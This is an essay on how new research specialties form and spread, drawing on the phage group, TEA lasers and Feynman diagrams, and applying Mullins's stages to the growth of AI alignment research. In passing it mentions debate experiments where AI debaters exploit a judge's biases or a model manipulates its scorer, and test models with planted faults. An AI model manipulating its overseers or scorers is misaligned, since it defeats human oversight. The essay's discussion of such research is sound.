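# How new research specialties take root in new places, and what this means for AI alignment

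## What a research specialty is and where alignment research is done

A research specialty is an area of research whose members know each other's work, share problems and methods, and train newcomers in them. Radio astronomy, which studies the sky through the radio waves that reach Earth, is an example. Specialties tend to begin with a few people in a few places, and only some spread to groups in many universities and several countries. Sociologists of science have studied this process since the 1960s. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is a young specialty that is still spreading and can be compared with older ones.

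A discipline is bigger than a specialty and has official standing. Astronomy has its own departments, degrees and journals, and a student can finish a degree in it without using a radio telescope. A specialty can last for years without its own department or degree, sometimes within one discipline and sometimes across several.

An invisible college is a set of researchers at different institutions who keep in regular informal contact about the same problems. Robert Boyle used the phrase in letters in the 1640s for a circle of natural philosophers that predated the Royal Society. The historian Derek de Solla Price revived it in the 1960s for modern scientists who share drafts and news well before journal publication. A local node is a group at one university or in one city that practices or teaches a specialty and recruits newcomers. The Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell,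 is a local node of alignment research.

The first researchers to study such social groups had to find out whether they existed, since scientists in the same area might simply have read each other's papers without any personal contact. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) looked back on her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges* and on a small conference that Price held in his office at Yale for people starting to work on the subject. Nicholas Mullins, who later described the stages by which a specialty forms, was among them. Their first studies did find a distinctive social structure. Crane called the general model built on it "highly speculative" because the data were limited and came from single points in time, while the model described change over time. She added that later studies had mostly supported the ideas.

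### Alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The problem arises because developers train a large neural network on data and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the network can score well in training without having picked up the goal they had in mind. Some researchers work on training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's preferences between its answers. Others work on interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, or on evaluations that test for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work people can no longer easily check. "AI safety" is a broader term that also covers misuse, security and policy.

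People in the field disagree about what counts as alignment research. In June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. They later called their original title, which left out "superintelligent", "unnecessarily provocative". A commenter in the discussion, *psa almost nobody is working on alignment*, replied that work on today's models counts too, and guessed that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". Nearly everyone who has tried to measure the field's size has instead counted AI safety, which is much larger and easier to recognise from outside.

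### From Oxford to the campuses

The first institutes were small and mostly theoretical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study risks to humanity's long-term future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit now in Berkeley, began in 2000 but turned to the risks of AI only in 2005. In 2013 it moved from public outreach to mathematics about idealised agents. Neither institute needed an advanced AI system to study.

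In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. This established alignment research, with doctoral students, in a leading computer science department. Companies formed alignment teams in the same years. In 2017 Paul Christiano at OpenAI, Jan Leike at DeepMind and colleagues at both companies published the method of learning from human preferences. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Independent nonprofits followed, including Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley and, later, Apollo Research in London.

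Governments entered the field in 2023, when Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the November summit at Bletchley Park. Canada and Australia have since funded institutes too. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

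University centres come last in this sequence only roughly. Stanford opened its Center for AI Safety in 2018, but most university groups are newer. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, David Bau's interpretability group at Northeastern and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team all date from 2022. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has CoRe Safe AI (Conceptual Research on Safe AI), funded by the foundation Coefficient Giving. Its website refers interested visitors to the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative, a student group there. In China, too, the research groups are concentrated at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The article cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, of 57 Chinese papers on frontier model safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

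### How many people

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) is the most detailed public count of people working on AI safety. It estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Of these, 604 are in technical research at 67 active organisations, and 500 are in policy, governance and advocacy at 49. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400.

The method was simple. McAleese listed every organisation he could find, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of people on safety. Sorting the technical entries by kind of employer shows where the work sits:

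| Kind of employer | Entries | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes | 45 | 332 | 55% |
| University groups | 16 | 131 | 22% |
| Teams at companies that build large AI models | 4 | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 2 | 51 | 8% |

On these figures, over half of the technical field works outside universities, large AI companies and governments. Few older specialties looked like that at a comparable age. The company row is probably the least reliable. It lists 30 people at Google DeepMind, though one commenter put the safety team there at more than 40, and it leaves out staff who spend only part of their time on safety. Even so, the true number cannot be very large. The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) says the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic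 flight.

The university row is probably too low as well, and this undercount matters more for the question of spread. McAleese searched for organisations, so the count misses professors who work on alignment without calling it that or without a named group. Some policy work is overcounted. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge is counted as 25, though one staff member guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerns the risks of advanced AI. But most revisions have been upward, and a reader who extrapolated from them suggested that the 2025 total could be short by 50 to 100 percent.

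McAleese's growth rates, 24 percent a year for technical organisations and 21 percent for the people in them, are less reliable than his totals. He assumed that each organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded, so his 2010 figure includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind. This inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. A reader who had been around in 2015 objected that the field then had at most 30 people, not 50, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

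*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a newer count, a several-week effort that spring for MATS, a research training programme, to find every organisation in AI safety and estimate its staff and spending. The notes omit the totals, which they leave for MATS to publish. They explain that any such total will be imprecise because some people hold leadership or advisory roles at several organisations, it is hard to know where to count contractors, and some groups devote only part of their effort to AI.

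*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the number of AI safety papers at the conferences it covered rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. The number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Conference papers usually have several authors, so a technical field of about 600 people would struggle to produce 1,282 in a year alone. Much of the work must come from researchers outside the listed safety organisations.

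The acknowledgements and affiliations on the papers show the same pattern. At the three main machine-learning conferences, 5 of the 9 safety papers accepted in 2019 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. For 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, the figure was 150 of 954. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change this. Researchers in new places have probably taken up the subject, and people already doing related work have probably started to describe it in terms that a classifier recognises as safety. Only the first of these is spread in the sense that matters here.

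### From philosophy to experiments

In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion about alignment takes place, published a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. The events include the founding of organisations, publications, grants and public statements. For each event, the dataset gives a primary source, the year, the actor (129 in total), the research direction (18 in total), the type of event, any sum of money and the compiler's confidence.

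The main finding is that the work shifted from philosophical to empirical. Foundations and strategy, which covers broad reasoning about humanity's future and the mathematics of idealised agents, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. Researchers and their institutes accounted for 56 percent of the early events and 29 percent of the latest. Industry's share reached 26 percent in the latest period, and government's rose from zero to 24 percent.

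These percentages are less reliable than they look. Only nine events are recorded from 2005 to 2013, so 67 percent means six events, and two or three forgotten workshops would change the figure a lot. The period since 2024 has 82 events even without the grants. The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much was collected, not how much happened, because recent years came from detailed searches of live sources and early years largely from retrospectives. The same warning applies to the finding that 2024 was a record year for new organisations, with 24 foundings against 7 in 2025. Agreement with McAleese's count about foundings would be weak confirmation, because the compiler took new organisations from an analysis of the field's growth on the EA Forum, where McAleese's count also appeared.

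The shift is easier to believe than its exact size, because evidence gathered in other ways also shows it. *Whose Safety?* found that recent safety papers rely on benchmarks and the internals of models. CoRe Safe AI gives a similar history on its website. It says early work dealt either with the AI of the day, such as self-driving cars, or with systems that did not exist yet, which researchers could approach only through abstract ideas about agents and power. Once there were capable language models, "alignment" could refer to something concrete and researchers could run experiments. The centre welcomes this but argues that attention to present systems alone could hide future problems, so it continues to do conceptual work. Work in the older directions has declined but not stopped.

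This change affects how the specialty spreads. A philosopher in 2008 could take part with a library and a few correspondents, while a student who wants to run experiments on language models in 2026 needs access to models, computing time, and preferably someone nearby who has done it before. But any university with a machine-learning group already has much of what these experiments require, which was not true when the work was on the mathematics of idealised agents.

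The headcounts and the dataset are not enough to determine how much these things matter. The dataset has no tag for place, and a founding date doesn't show why a group started in Pittsburgh rather than another city with a good computer science department, or why one group lasted when another broke up after its first students left. What makes a specialty appear and persist in a place where nobody did it before?

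## How scattered researchers become a specialty: the phage group

A specialty has to form somewhere before it can spread. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins based a general account of how specialties form on one case, the phage group, whose members used viruses that infect bacteria (phages) to find out how genes work. He published the account in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972) and applied it to American sociology in a book the next year. He and Belver Griffith also wrote in 1972 about close-knit groups in scientific change more generally. Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012) describes Mullins's account at length and rejects much of it.

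### Four ties and four stages

Mullins tracked four kinds of tie between scientists. Communication means serious discussion of current research, regardless of institution, rank or discipline. Co-authorship means reporting results together. Apprenticeship links a student to the teacher who trains and sponsors them, and colleagueship links two scientists who work in the same laboratory. Mullins considered communication central because he thought scientists judge new work mainly by discussing it with colleagues who understand it.

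His four stages differ in which ties exist and how settled they are:

| Stage | Ties | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm group | Few or none | At least two established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without having met |
| Network | Mostly communication and co-authorship, in pairs and threes | Fewer people work alone, but partners change often |
| Cluster | All four, concentrated at one or a few institutions | Three or more researchers with doctorates, plus students; a name and a culture of their own |
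| Specialty | All four, across many institutions | Regular training, and recruitment into posts that institutions define as belonging to the specialty |

Most groups never reach the final stage. To develop further, a network needs a research success that persuades others the approach is worth taking up. It then needs a programme, an explicit agreement about what to work on and how, because people who merely move from one problem to the next do not stay together as a group. It also needs a leader to organise the work and a centre where students can train alongside researchers. Success leads to the final stage. Students begin to do well on their own, and because one institution cannot hold them all, other universities hire them. Members then know some of each other's work but lose much of the community spirit.

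### A pair becomes a network

Max Delbrück, a physicist from Berlin, began working on phage at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1938. Phages are very simple and reproduce fast. One particle infects a bacterium, and half an hour later some 200 come out. When the war ruled out a return to Germany, Delbrück took a junior physics post at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on biology.

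At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who was working on phage in New York. *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Delbrück, reports Luria's later remark that they were probably the only two people interested in phage from the standpoint of molecular biology. Two people are the minimum for a paradigm group, and these two became a very small network the next summer, when they did experiments together at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island.

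Their research success came in 1943, on the question of why a few bacteria in a culture survive an attack by phage. Perhaps contact with the phage made a small, constant fraction of the bacteria adapt, or perhaps some had mutated by chance before the phage arrived. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to phage. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few sensitive cells, and counting the survivors in each. The variation among those counts could then be compared with the variation among samples from a single culture.

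If each of N bacteria has the same small chance p of adapting on contact with the phage, the number of survivors averages Np and, as in random sampling, has a variance of about Np. If resistance instead comes from mutation, a cell that mutates ten divisions before the phage arrives leaves 1,024 (2^10) resistant descendants, while one that mutates just before the attack leaves only itself. Most cultures should then have few survivors, and an occasional one should have a huge number. Luria wrote to Delbrück about the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück supplied a full mathematical theory. The experiments clearly favoured mutation and gave the first real evidence that bacteria inherit through genes as higher organisms do.

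Delbrück and Luria lived in different cities and worked together largely through letters and visits. They recruited their third member, the St. Louis microbiologist Alfred Hershey, in the same way. Delbrück invited him to Nashville at the start of 1943, and Luria gave a seminar in St. Louis at the end of the year. The group now had communication and co-authorship but hardly any apprenticeship. Delbrück had no biology students at Vanderbilt, and his only recruit there, A. H. Doermann, already had a doctorate.

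### The treaty and the summer course

Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories got different results, the cause could be a mistake, a real discovery or just a different virus. Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same host, strain B of the bacterium *E. coli*. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) calls the treaty an important technical decision. The treaty also supplied part of what Mullins called a programme. He counted the adoption of norms about which research to do, and how to present it, among the important events in the group's history.

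By concentrating on a few viruses, the phage group at first neglected lysogeny, in which a phage inserts its DNA into its host's and lies dormant for generations. Some phages can do this, but T4, one of the seven, always kills its host. *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun, 2024), a review of a recent history of the group, reports that the Americans excluded lysogeny simply because it interfered with their agenda. André Lwoff began work on it in Paris around 1949, and the Caltech group did eventually study a dormant phage closely.

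The treaty did not address the shortage of students. According to Mullins, Delbrück saw in the early 1940s that ordinary university teaching would not produce enough of them in time to sustain the momentum of the first discoveries. He therefore started a summer course, first held at Cold Spring Harbor in 1945 with the support of the laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec. It ran every year for 26 years, with Delbrück as the main instructor for the first three. The students included biologists, biochemists and physicists, and ranged from new PhDs to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard, who came in 1947. Applicants for the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions.

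About 130 students attended the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them, or about three per course, became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That was a large number for such a small field, since only eight people had come to the first phage meeting in 1947.

We can't credit the course with all 30. Students chose to apply, the test kept out people who were uneasy with numbers, and existing phage workers sent people they thought suitable. Lark (2015) recalls in an oral history that members of Szilard's laboratory chose the phage course for Lark over a summer course in California. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) wrote in its annual report that many distinguished investigators had taken its summer courses before they made their famous discoveries, and had often learned there what was important to do. It added that it had to choose bright students. Bright students are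 more likely than others to make discoveries, with or without the course.

If 20 of the 30 would have entered the field anyway, the course added 10 people, or 8 percent of those who attended. If only 5 would have, it added 25, or 19 percent. The attendance figures fit both cases, and telling them apart would require knowing what happened to equally keen applicants who did not get a place. The Academy's memoir has no such comparison and claims only that the course must at least have confirmed the students' initial interest.

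The count of 30 also leaves out people who took the course's techniques back to other fields. *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* (Maloy, 2024) credits this course and its successors, along with their printed manuals, with bringing new methods to laboratories around the world. Even if all 30 would have studied phage without the course, they would not have met one another in the same way or learned the same techniques on the same viruses. For Mullins's purposes, those shared contacts and techniques may matter more than the number of converts.

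### From cluster to specialty

Delbrück accepted a chair at Caltech in December 1946, which finally gave the group a university base with its own students. Visitors came from Paris, Copenhagen and Geneva. In 1949 Delbrück stayed in California for the summer, and many of the others joined him. They held seminars several times a week, where he insisted that results fit "some form of pretty hypothesis". The National Academy of Sciences' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* compares Cold Spring Harbor to Mecca and Caltech to the Vatican. James Watson, who became Luria's doctoral student in 1947, wrote that the following summer at Cold Spring Harbor permanently fixed his approach to science and to people. Mullins looked for this kind of shared culture in a cluster.

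The phage meetings moved from Nashville to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and continued there every year through 1981, with hundreds of participants. The laboratory also held a broader annual symposium. The June 1953 symposium was about viruses, with most of the attention on phage, and 272 scientists attended (Cobb, 2013).

The group's membership was much less stable than its meetings. Mullins found that turnover was high, that most of the earliest members did not stay in phage research, and that recruitment was fastest in the network stage. Even the cluster had no constant core of people. Newcomers could join a group like this because its viruses, course and meetings stayed in place when individuals left.

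By about 1960, the Caltech phage group could replace its founder and its main method. Delbrück had turned in the 1950s to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that bends towards light, and Robert Edgar took over leadership of the group. Edgar and Wood's *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* describes how the work changed direction from 1960. Richard Epstein and Edgar had found mutations that stop the virus from growing under some conditions but not others, which let researchers study genes that the virus cannot live without.

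Delbrück tried to build a specialty around *Phycomyces* as he had around phage. From 1965 he organised eight workshops at Cold Spring Harbor over twelve years, each about two months long. More than 100 people came, about 13 per workshop, the same as in the early phage courses. The place, the leader and the way of recruiting were also the same, yet no new branch of biology grew out of the workshops. One comparison is weak evidence, particularly because biologists had many more openings in molecular work in 1965 than in 1945. But it suggests that a gifted organiser and a good summer course are not enough if the research does not open up problems that many other people want to solve.

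Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969) recalled that its symposium had for many years been, in effect, the professional meeting for molecular biologists, where they could see most of their friends and hear the unpublished results they needed. By the late 1960s the field had outgrown it, but many molecular biologists were still reluctant to found a society, partly because they preferred research to committees.

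### Objections to the model

Mullins built his model on one successful group. He believed most groups fail, but a study of one success cannot show which of his conditions the failed groups lacked. Many of them may also have had a leader and a programme. His book on American sociology added cases, but Harvey calls its account of sociology at Chicago seriously inaccurate. Mullins thought the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead helped break up the Chicago group in the 1930s. He did not mention the Depression, or that Robert Park, one of the department's leading figures, retired in 1934.

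Harvey also objects that the phage group acquired its name and identity only in hindsight. This is hard to reconcile with another of Harvey's criticisms, that Mullins overlooked a plan by Delbrück, Szilard and other physicists in the 1930s to take over part of biology. The dates suggest something in between. The researchers agreed to work on a common set of viruses in 1944, started a course in 1945 and held their own meeting in 1947, so they knew they belonged to a group, even if they didn't foresee that historians would call them founders of molecular biology.

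Mullins was inconsistent about how much Delbrück's personality mattered. He claimed that the move from one stage to the next needs no explanation in terms of individuals or the wider society, but he also wrote that it probably took someone with Delbrück's "charismatic force of personality" to generate the excitement of a growing cluster. The group survived after Delbrück lost interest, which suggests that such a person matters most early on.

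Mullins listed money among the things a group needs but did not explain where it comes from. Creager (2010) gives part of the answer in *The paradox of the phage group*. Phages are viruses, and American charities were funding virus research because of polio and cancer. The Caltech project that Delbrück joined in 1938 was meant to explain the role of viruses in cancer. The polio charity known for its March of Dimes appeal later funded his phage research. With his backing, it also gave Watson a fellowship after Watson lost another one for moving to Cambridge. This history adds to the model more than it contradicts it, but it means that the group's growth depended partly on fear of diseases that few of its members were studying.

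The model's connection with Thomas Kuhn's theory of science is weak. Kuhn held that scientists normally solve puzzles within an accepted framework, a paradigm, until too many results fail to fit and a revolution replaces it. Mullins borrowed the word "paradigm" but, as Harvey notes, never discussed the failures and crises that drive change in Kuhn's theory. In 1973 he renamed his first stage the "normal stage", although work in that stage is loose and uncoordinated, the opposite of Kuhn's normal science. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, finds little sign that researchers before and after 1953 worked in frameworks too different to compare. Three of the scientists who helped establish the modern theory of protein synthesis had started out in the rival camp.

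The model's stages work nearly as well without Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, because anyone can record who talks to, writes with, trains and works beside whom without deciding what a paradigm is. But the model then describes only how a group organises itself, and explains almost nothing about why its ideas turned out to be good.

### How much of molecular biology came from phage

In 1969 Delbrück, Luria and Hershey won the Nobel Prize, and Caltech's magazine, Engineering and Science, traced a "fairly direct line" from Delbrück's early experiments to Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953. Gunther Stent, a member of the group, also saw phage work as the main root of molecular biology. The crystallographer John Kendrew replied that there were two roots. The Americans asked how genes carry information, while a British school used X-rays to find the three-dimensional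 shapes of large molecules. Watson came from the phage group and Crick from the British school, so their model of DNA joined the two.

Olby thinks that even this version is too neat. Biochemists supplied many of the techniques, including chromatography, which Erwin Chargaff used to show in 1949 that DNA was more varied than chemists had assumed. Oswald Avery and colleagues had already shown in 1944 that DNA could pass a heritable trait from one bacterium to another. Among the founders, Crick and Delbrück were physicists, but Luria had trained in medicine and Watson in biology. Creager reaches a similar conclusion in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group* by tracing the use of one tool, radioactive phosphorus. Phage researchers who labelled viruses with it in the 1950s were drawing on the practices of radiation geneticists and biochemists even as they tried to establish their own field.

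All this concerns how much of molecular biology the phage group was responsible for, so Mullins's account of how the group itself formed can still be correct. But it does show a gap in his stages, which follow one cluster as it grows and disperses and don't cover a specialty that forms when several clusters meet. The most famous result of the period came from a member of one cluster working in another cluster's laboratory.

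### Where alignment stands

Alignment also formed from several groups, and it acquired Mullins's ties in an unusual order. The early institutes in Oxford and Berkeley created colleagueship by giving a few people shared offices, long before universities trained doctoral students in the subject. Apprenticeship in a leading computer science department came with CHAI in 2016. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) is probably the nearest equivalent to the experiment of 1943. Like Luria and Delbrück's experiment, it was a collaboration between researchers at different institutions, and it gave others a technique to copy and extend.

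Mullins's test for a specialty is regular training and recruitment into defined posts, and alignment already meets it in some places. Companies, nonprofits and government institutes hire people to work on alignment, and training programmes such as MATS prepare people for those jobs. But the university groups at MIT, Peking University and Northeastern are much closer to clusters, since each centres on one professor and that professor's students.

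The Alignment Workshops, hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, are the field's closest counterpart to the phage meetings. According to FAR.AI's list of the workshops, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, the first brought together 80 machine-learning researchers in San Francisco in February 2023. The next were in New Orleans, Vienna, Santa Cruz, Singapore and San Diego. The London workshop in March 2026 had more than 200 participants (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

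These numbers are a poor guide to the field's growth, because the London participants included policymakers and other practitioners, while the organisers of the first workshop described theirs as leading machine-learning researchers. The first phage meeting was for people who already worked on phage, whereas the Alignment Workshops bring alignment researchers together with prominent people from the much larger field of machine learning. The San Diego workshop, for example, took place just before NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. This is a sensible way to win over established scientists, but it does not replace what Cold Spring Harbor offered. People there took the course, attended the meeting and stayed for the summer to do experiments together. A two-day event that changes city each time cannot provide that training and shared research, so in alignment, training programmes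 and local nodes have to.

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the phage treaty. At the London workshop, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave argued that the main obstacle to coordination on AI safety is the lack of a shared standard for what makes a system safe. Without one, companies and governments cannot hold each other to account. The phage treaty settled only what researchers experimented on, not what counted as a good result. Alignment researchers could likewise agree on common test systems long before they agree on when an AI system is safe enough.

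Two of the London talks show why common test systems would help. Both dealt with debate, a method of oversight in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit the judge's biases. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can make it harder for a model in training to manipulate the system that scores it. Both results may well be correct, but unless the two teams used the same models, judges and tasks, it is hard to tell which difference between the experiments explains the different results, a problem phage researchers also had before 1944.

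Alignment research has partial substitutes for the phage treaty. Researchers can download open models and run the same tests on them, and recent safety papers rely heavily on shared benchmarks. Neither provides the stability that the T phages did. Biologists were still learning from T4 more than twenty years after the treaty, while developers replace a language model within months, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. The most capable models also belong to companies that restrict what outsiders can examine. A strict agreement could also hide things, as lysogeny shows. If everyone tested the same few models, problems that appear only in other kinds of system could go unnoticed for years.

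A formal agreement would also be hard to reach. Delbrück had to persuade only a small number of people, most of whom had little to lose, whereas alignment researchers are spread over more than a hundred organisations, some of which compete with each other. A later episode in phage research may be a better precedent. Most early work used T2, but researchers moved to T4 without any treaty. According to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*, this happened largely because two major studies used T4. One was by Epstein and Edgar, who then gave their large collection of mutants to anyone who wanted it. The equivalent in alignment would be a set of models with known, deliberately planted faults that any group could use freely to test methods for finding or correcting them.

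## How research skills travel from person to person: Feynman diagrams

A laboratory that received Epstein and Edgar's mutants still had to know how to work with phage, and the summer course taught much of that at the bench. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by working with someone who has it, and that is hard to learn from texts alone. A specialty can spread by post unless it relies heavily on tacit knowledge, in which case its practitioners must travel or newcomers must come to them.

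### Building a laser from a description

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied tacit knowledge by following laboratories that wanted to copy a new kind of laser. The TEA laser produces a powerful beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. This is difficult because electricity tends to cross gas at that pressure in a single arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem with pulses too short for an arc to form. The laboratory had a working laser in 1968 and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

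By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins found them by asking each one for the names of others. As a check, he searched for papers that cited the original articles, but found only one of the seven this way. He also criticised Crane's work on invisible colleges, arguing that citations and questionnaires pick up only the influences that scientists can name.

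Collins then interviewed people at all seven laboratories and at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Two people described trying to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

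Scientists had deliberately left some information out of the articles. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Scientists at competing laboratories let visitors in and answered their questions but volunteered little, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without a detail they needed.

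Other details were missing because the builders didn't know they were important. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant, and it took an experienced visitor from Origin to notice. Treating an unimportant detail as essential did just as much harm. One source laboratory handed out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes at all. Meanwhile, another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000.

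Franker articles would have reduced deliberate secrecy, which is different from tacit knowledge. By the time Collins wrote, one unusually detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build from it, but first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. So contact was necessary in practice in 1970 and 1971, but we can't tell how much of it candid writing could have replaced. Contact did not guarantee a working laser. Many attempts failed after a visit and needed more visits and calls, and even at successful laboratories a big laser might work one day in five.

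Collins acknowledged that he had picked a favourable case. The technique was new, so nobody had learned it as a student, and the skill went into making visible objects such as electrodes. Theoretical physics is a harder test, because a theorist's tools are already on paper.

### A theorist's tool

Quantum electrodynamics is the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Physicists can't solve its equations exactly, so they calculate a series of corrections. In the 1940s many terms in this series came out infinite, and there were too many terms to keep track of, with about ten in a second-order calculation and nearly a thousand at eighth order. In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced simple line drawings that each stand for a term, with rules for turning the drawing into mathematics. Freeman Dyson then showed how to use the diagrams to find and cancel the infinities at every order.

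Few of Feynman's first listeners understood him, and he was slow to publish, according to *Drawing Theories Apart*, a Physics Today review of the historian David Kaiser's book on the diagrams. The diagrams spread largely through Dyson and the young theorists around him at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The postdocs there shared a single office in the autumn of 1948, according to Kaiser's *Teaching Feynman's Tools* (2020). In *Spreading the tools of theory*, Kaiser, Ito and Hall argue that physicists learn and pass on theoretical skills in much the same way as experimental ones.

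Kaiser then joined three mathematical modellers to measure the spread. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams in the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the first two countries and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union, where the diagrams arrived later. The researchers had to go through the journals page by page, because in the early years many authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and a few years later many used the diagrams without citing either.

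In each country, over 80 percent of the early adopters were graduate students or postdocs when they first used the diagrams. Older physicists mostly kept to the methods they knew. This may partly reflect the make-up of the profession, since graduate enrolment in American physics was growing faster than in any other field. Comparing the 80 percent with the share of young people among all theorists would help show how much.

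The historical records also showed how physicists learned the diagrams. Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in the three countries in which a few physicists learned them well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Practically everyone else had dealt repeatedly with other users first. This is strong evidence that physicists normally learned through personal contact, but weaker evidence that they had to. A few did learn without it, and others might have been able to. A student in a department full of users would have talked to them anyway, and so counts as a case of contact even if the articles would have been enough.

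### The arithmetic of an epidemic

Bettencourt and colleagues fitted their counts with models that epidemiologists use for disease. The simplest is called SIR, after its three groups of people: susceptible, infected and recovered. For an idea, the infected are those who have adopted it. Three equations give the yearly change in each group:

dS/dt = Λ − βSI/N − μS

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

dR/dt = γI − μR

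| Symbol | Meaning | Best fit for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| S | People who could adopt the diagrams but have not | 114 at the start |
| I | Adopters | 12 at the start |
| R | People who have stopped using the diagrams for good | About 1 at the start |
| N | Everyone: S + I + R | About 127 at the start |
| Λ | New susceptible people arriving, such as graduate students | 40 a year |
| β | Rate at which one adopter wins over others when everyone else is susceptible | 0.534 a year |
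| γ | Rate at which adopters lose interest ("recover") | 0.0085 a year |
| μ | Rate at which people leave the community | 0.036 a year |

The term βSI/N is the number of new adopters a year. Each adopter would produce β new adopters a year if everyone they met were susceptible, but only a fraction S/N of the community is. Adopters leave the group at the combined rate γ + μ, so they stay for an average of 1/(γ + μ) years.

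The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new adopters that one adopter produces in a population that has not yet met the idea. (It is unrelated to R, the recovered group.) It equals the number of people an adopter wins over per year multiplied by the number of years the adopter keeps doing so, or R0 = β/(γ + μ). The idea spreads if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For the United States, the best fit gives 0.534/(0.0085 + 0.036), or about 12. An American adopter won over only about one person every two years, but could continue for about 22 years.

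The calculation shows how much the spread depends on people staying. As an illustration, not a finding of the study, if American adopters had passed the diagrams on at the same rate but for only two years each, R0 would have been 0.534 × 2, or about 1.07. The idea would still have spread, but with nearly everyone still susceptible, the number of adopters would have taken about 20 years to double, compared with about 17 months in the original fit. To get R0 back to 12, each adopter would have had to win over six people a year.

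Two years is a plausible figure. Student organisers often graduate or move on within a couple of years, and some of the most important physicists also moved on early. By 1953 Feynman was working almost entirely on superfluid helium, and Dyson changed fields the same year. But some of Feynman's students kept using the diagrams under his supervision, so people can keep passing on a skill after they stop using it themselves.

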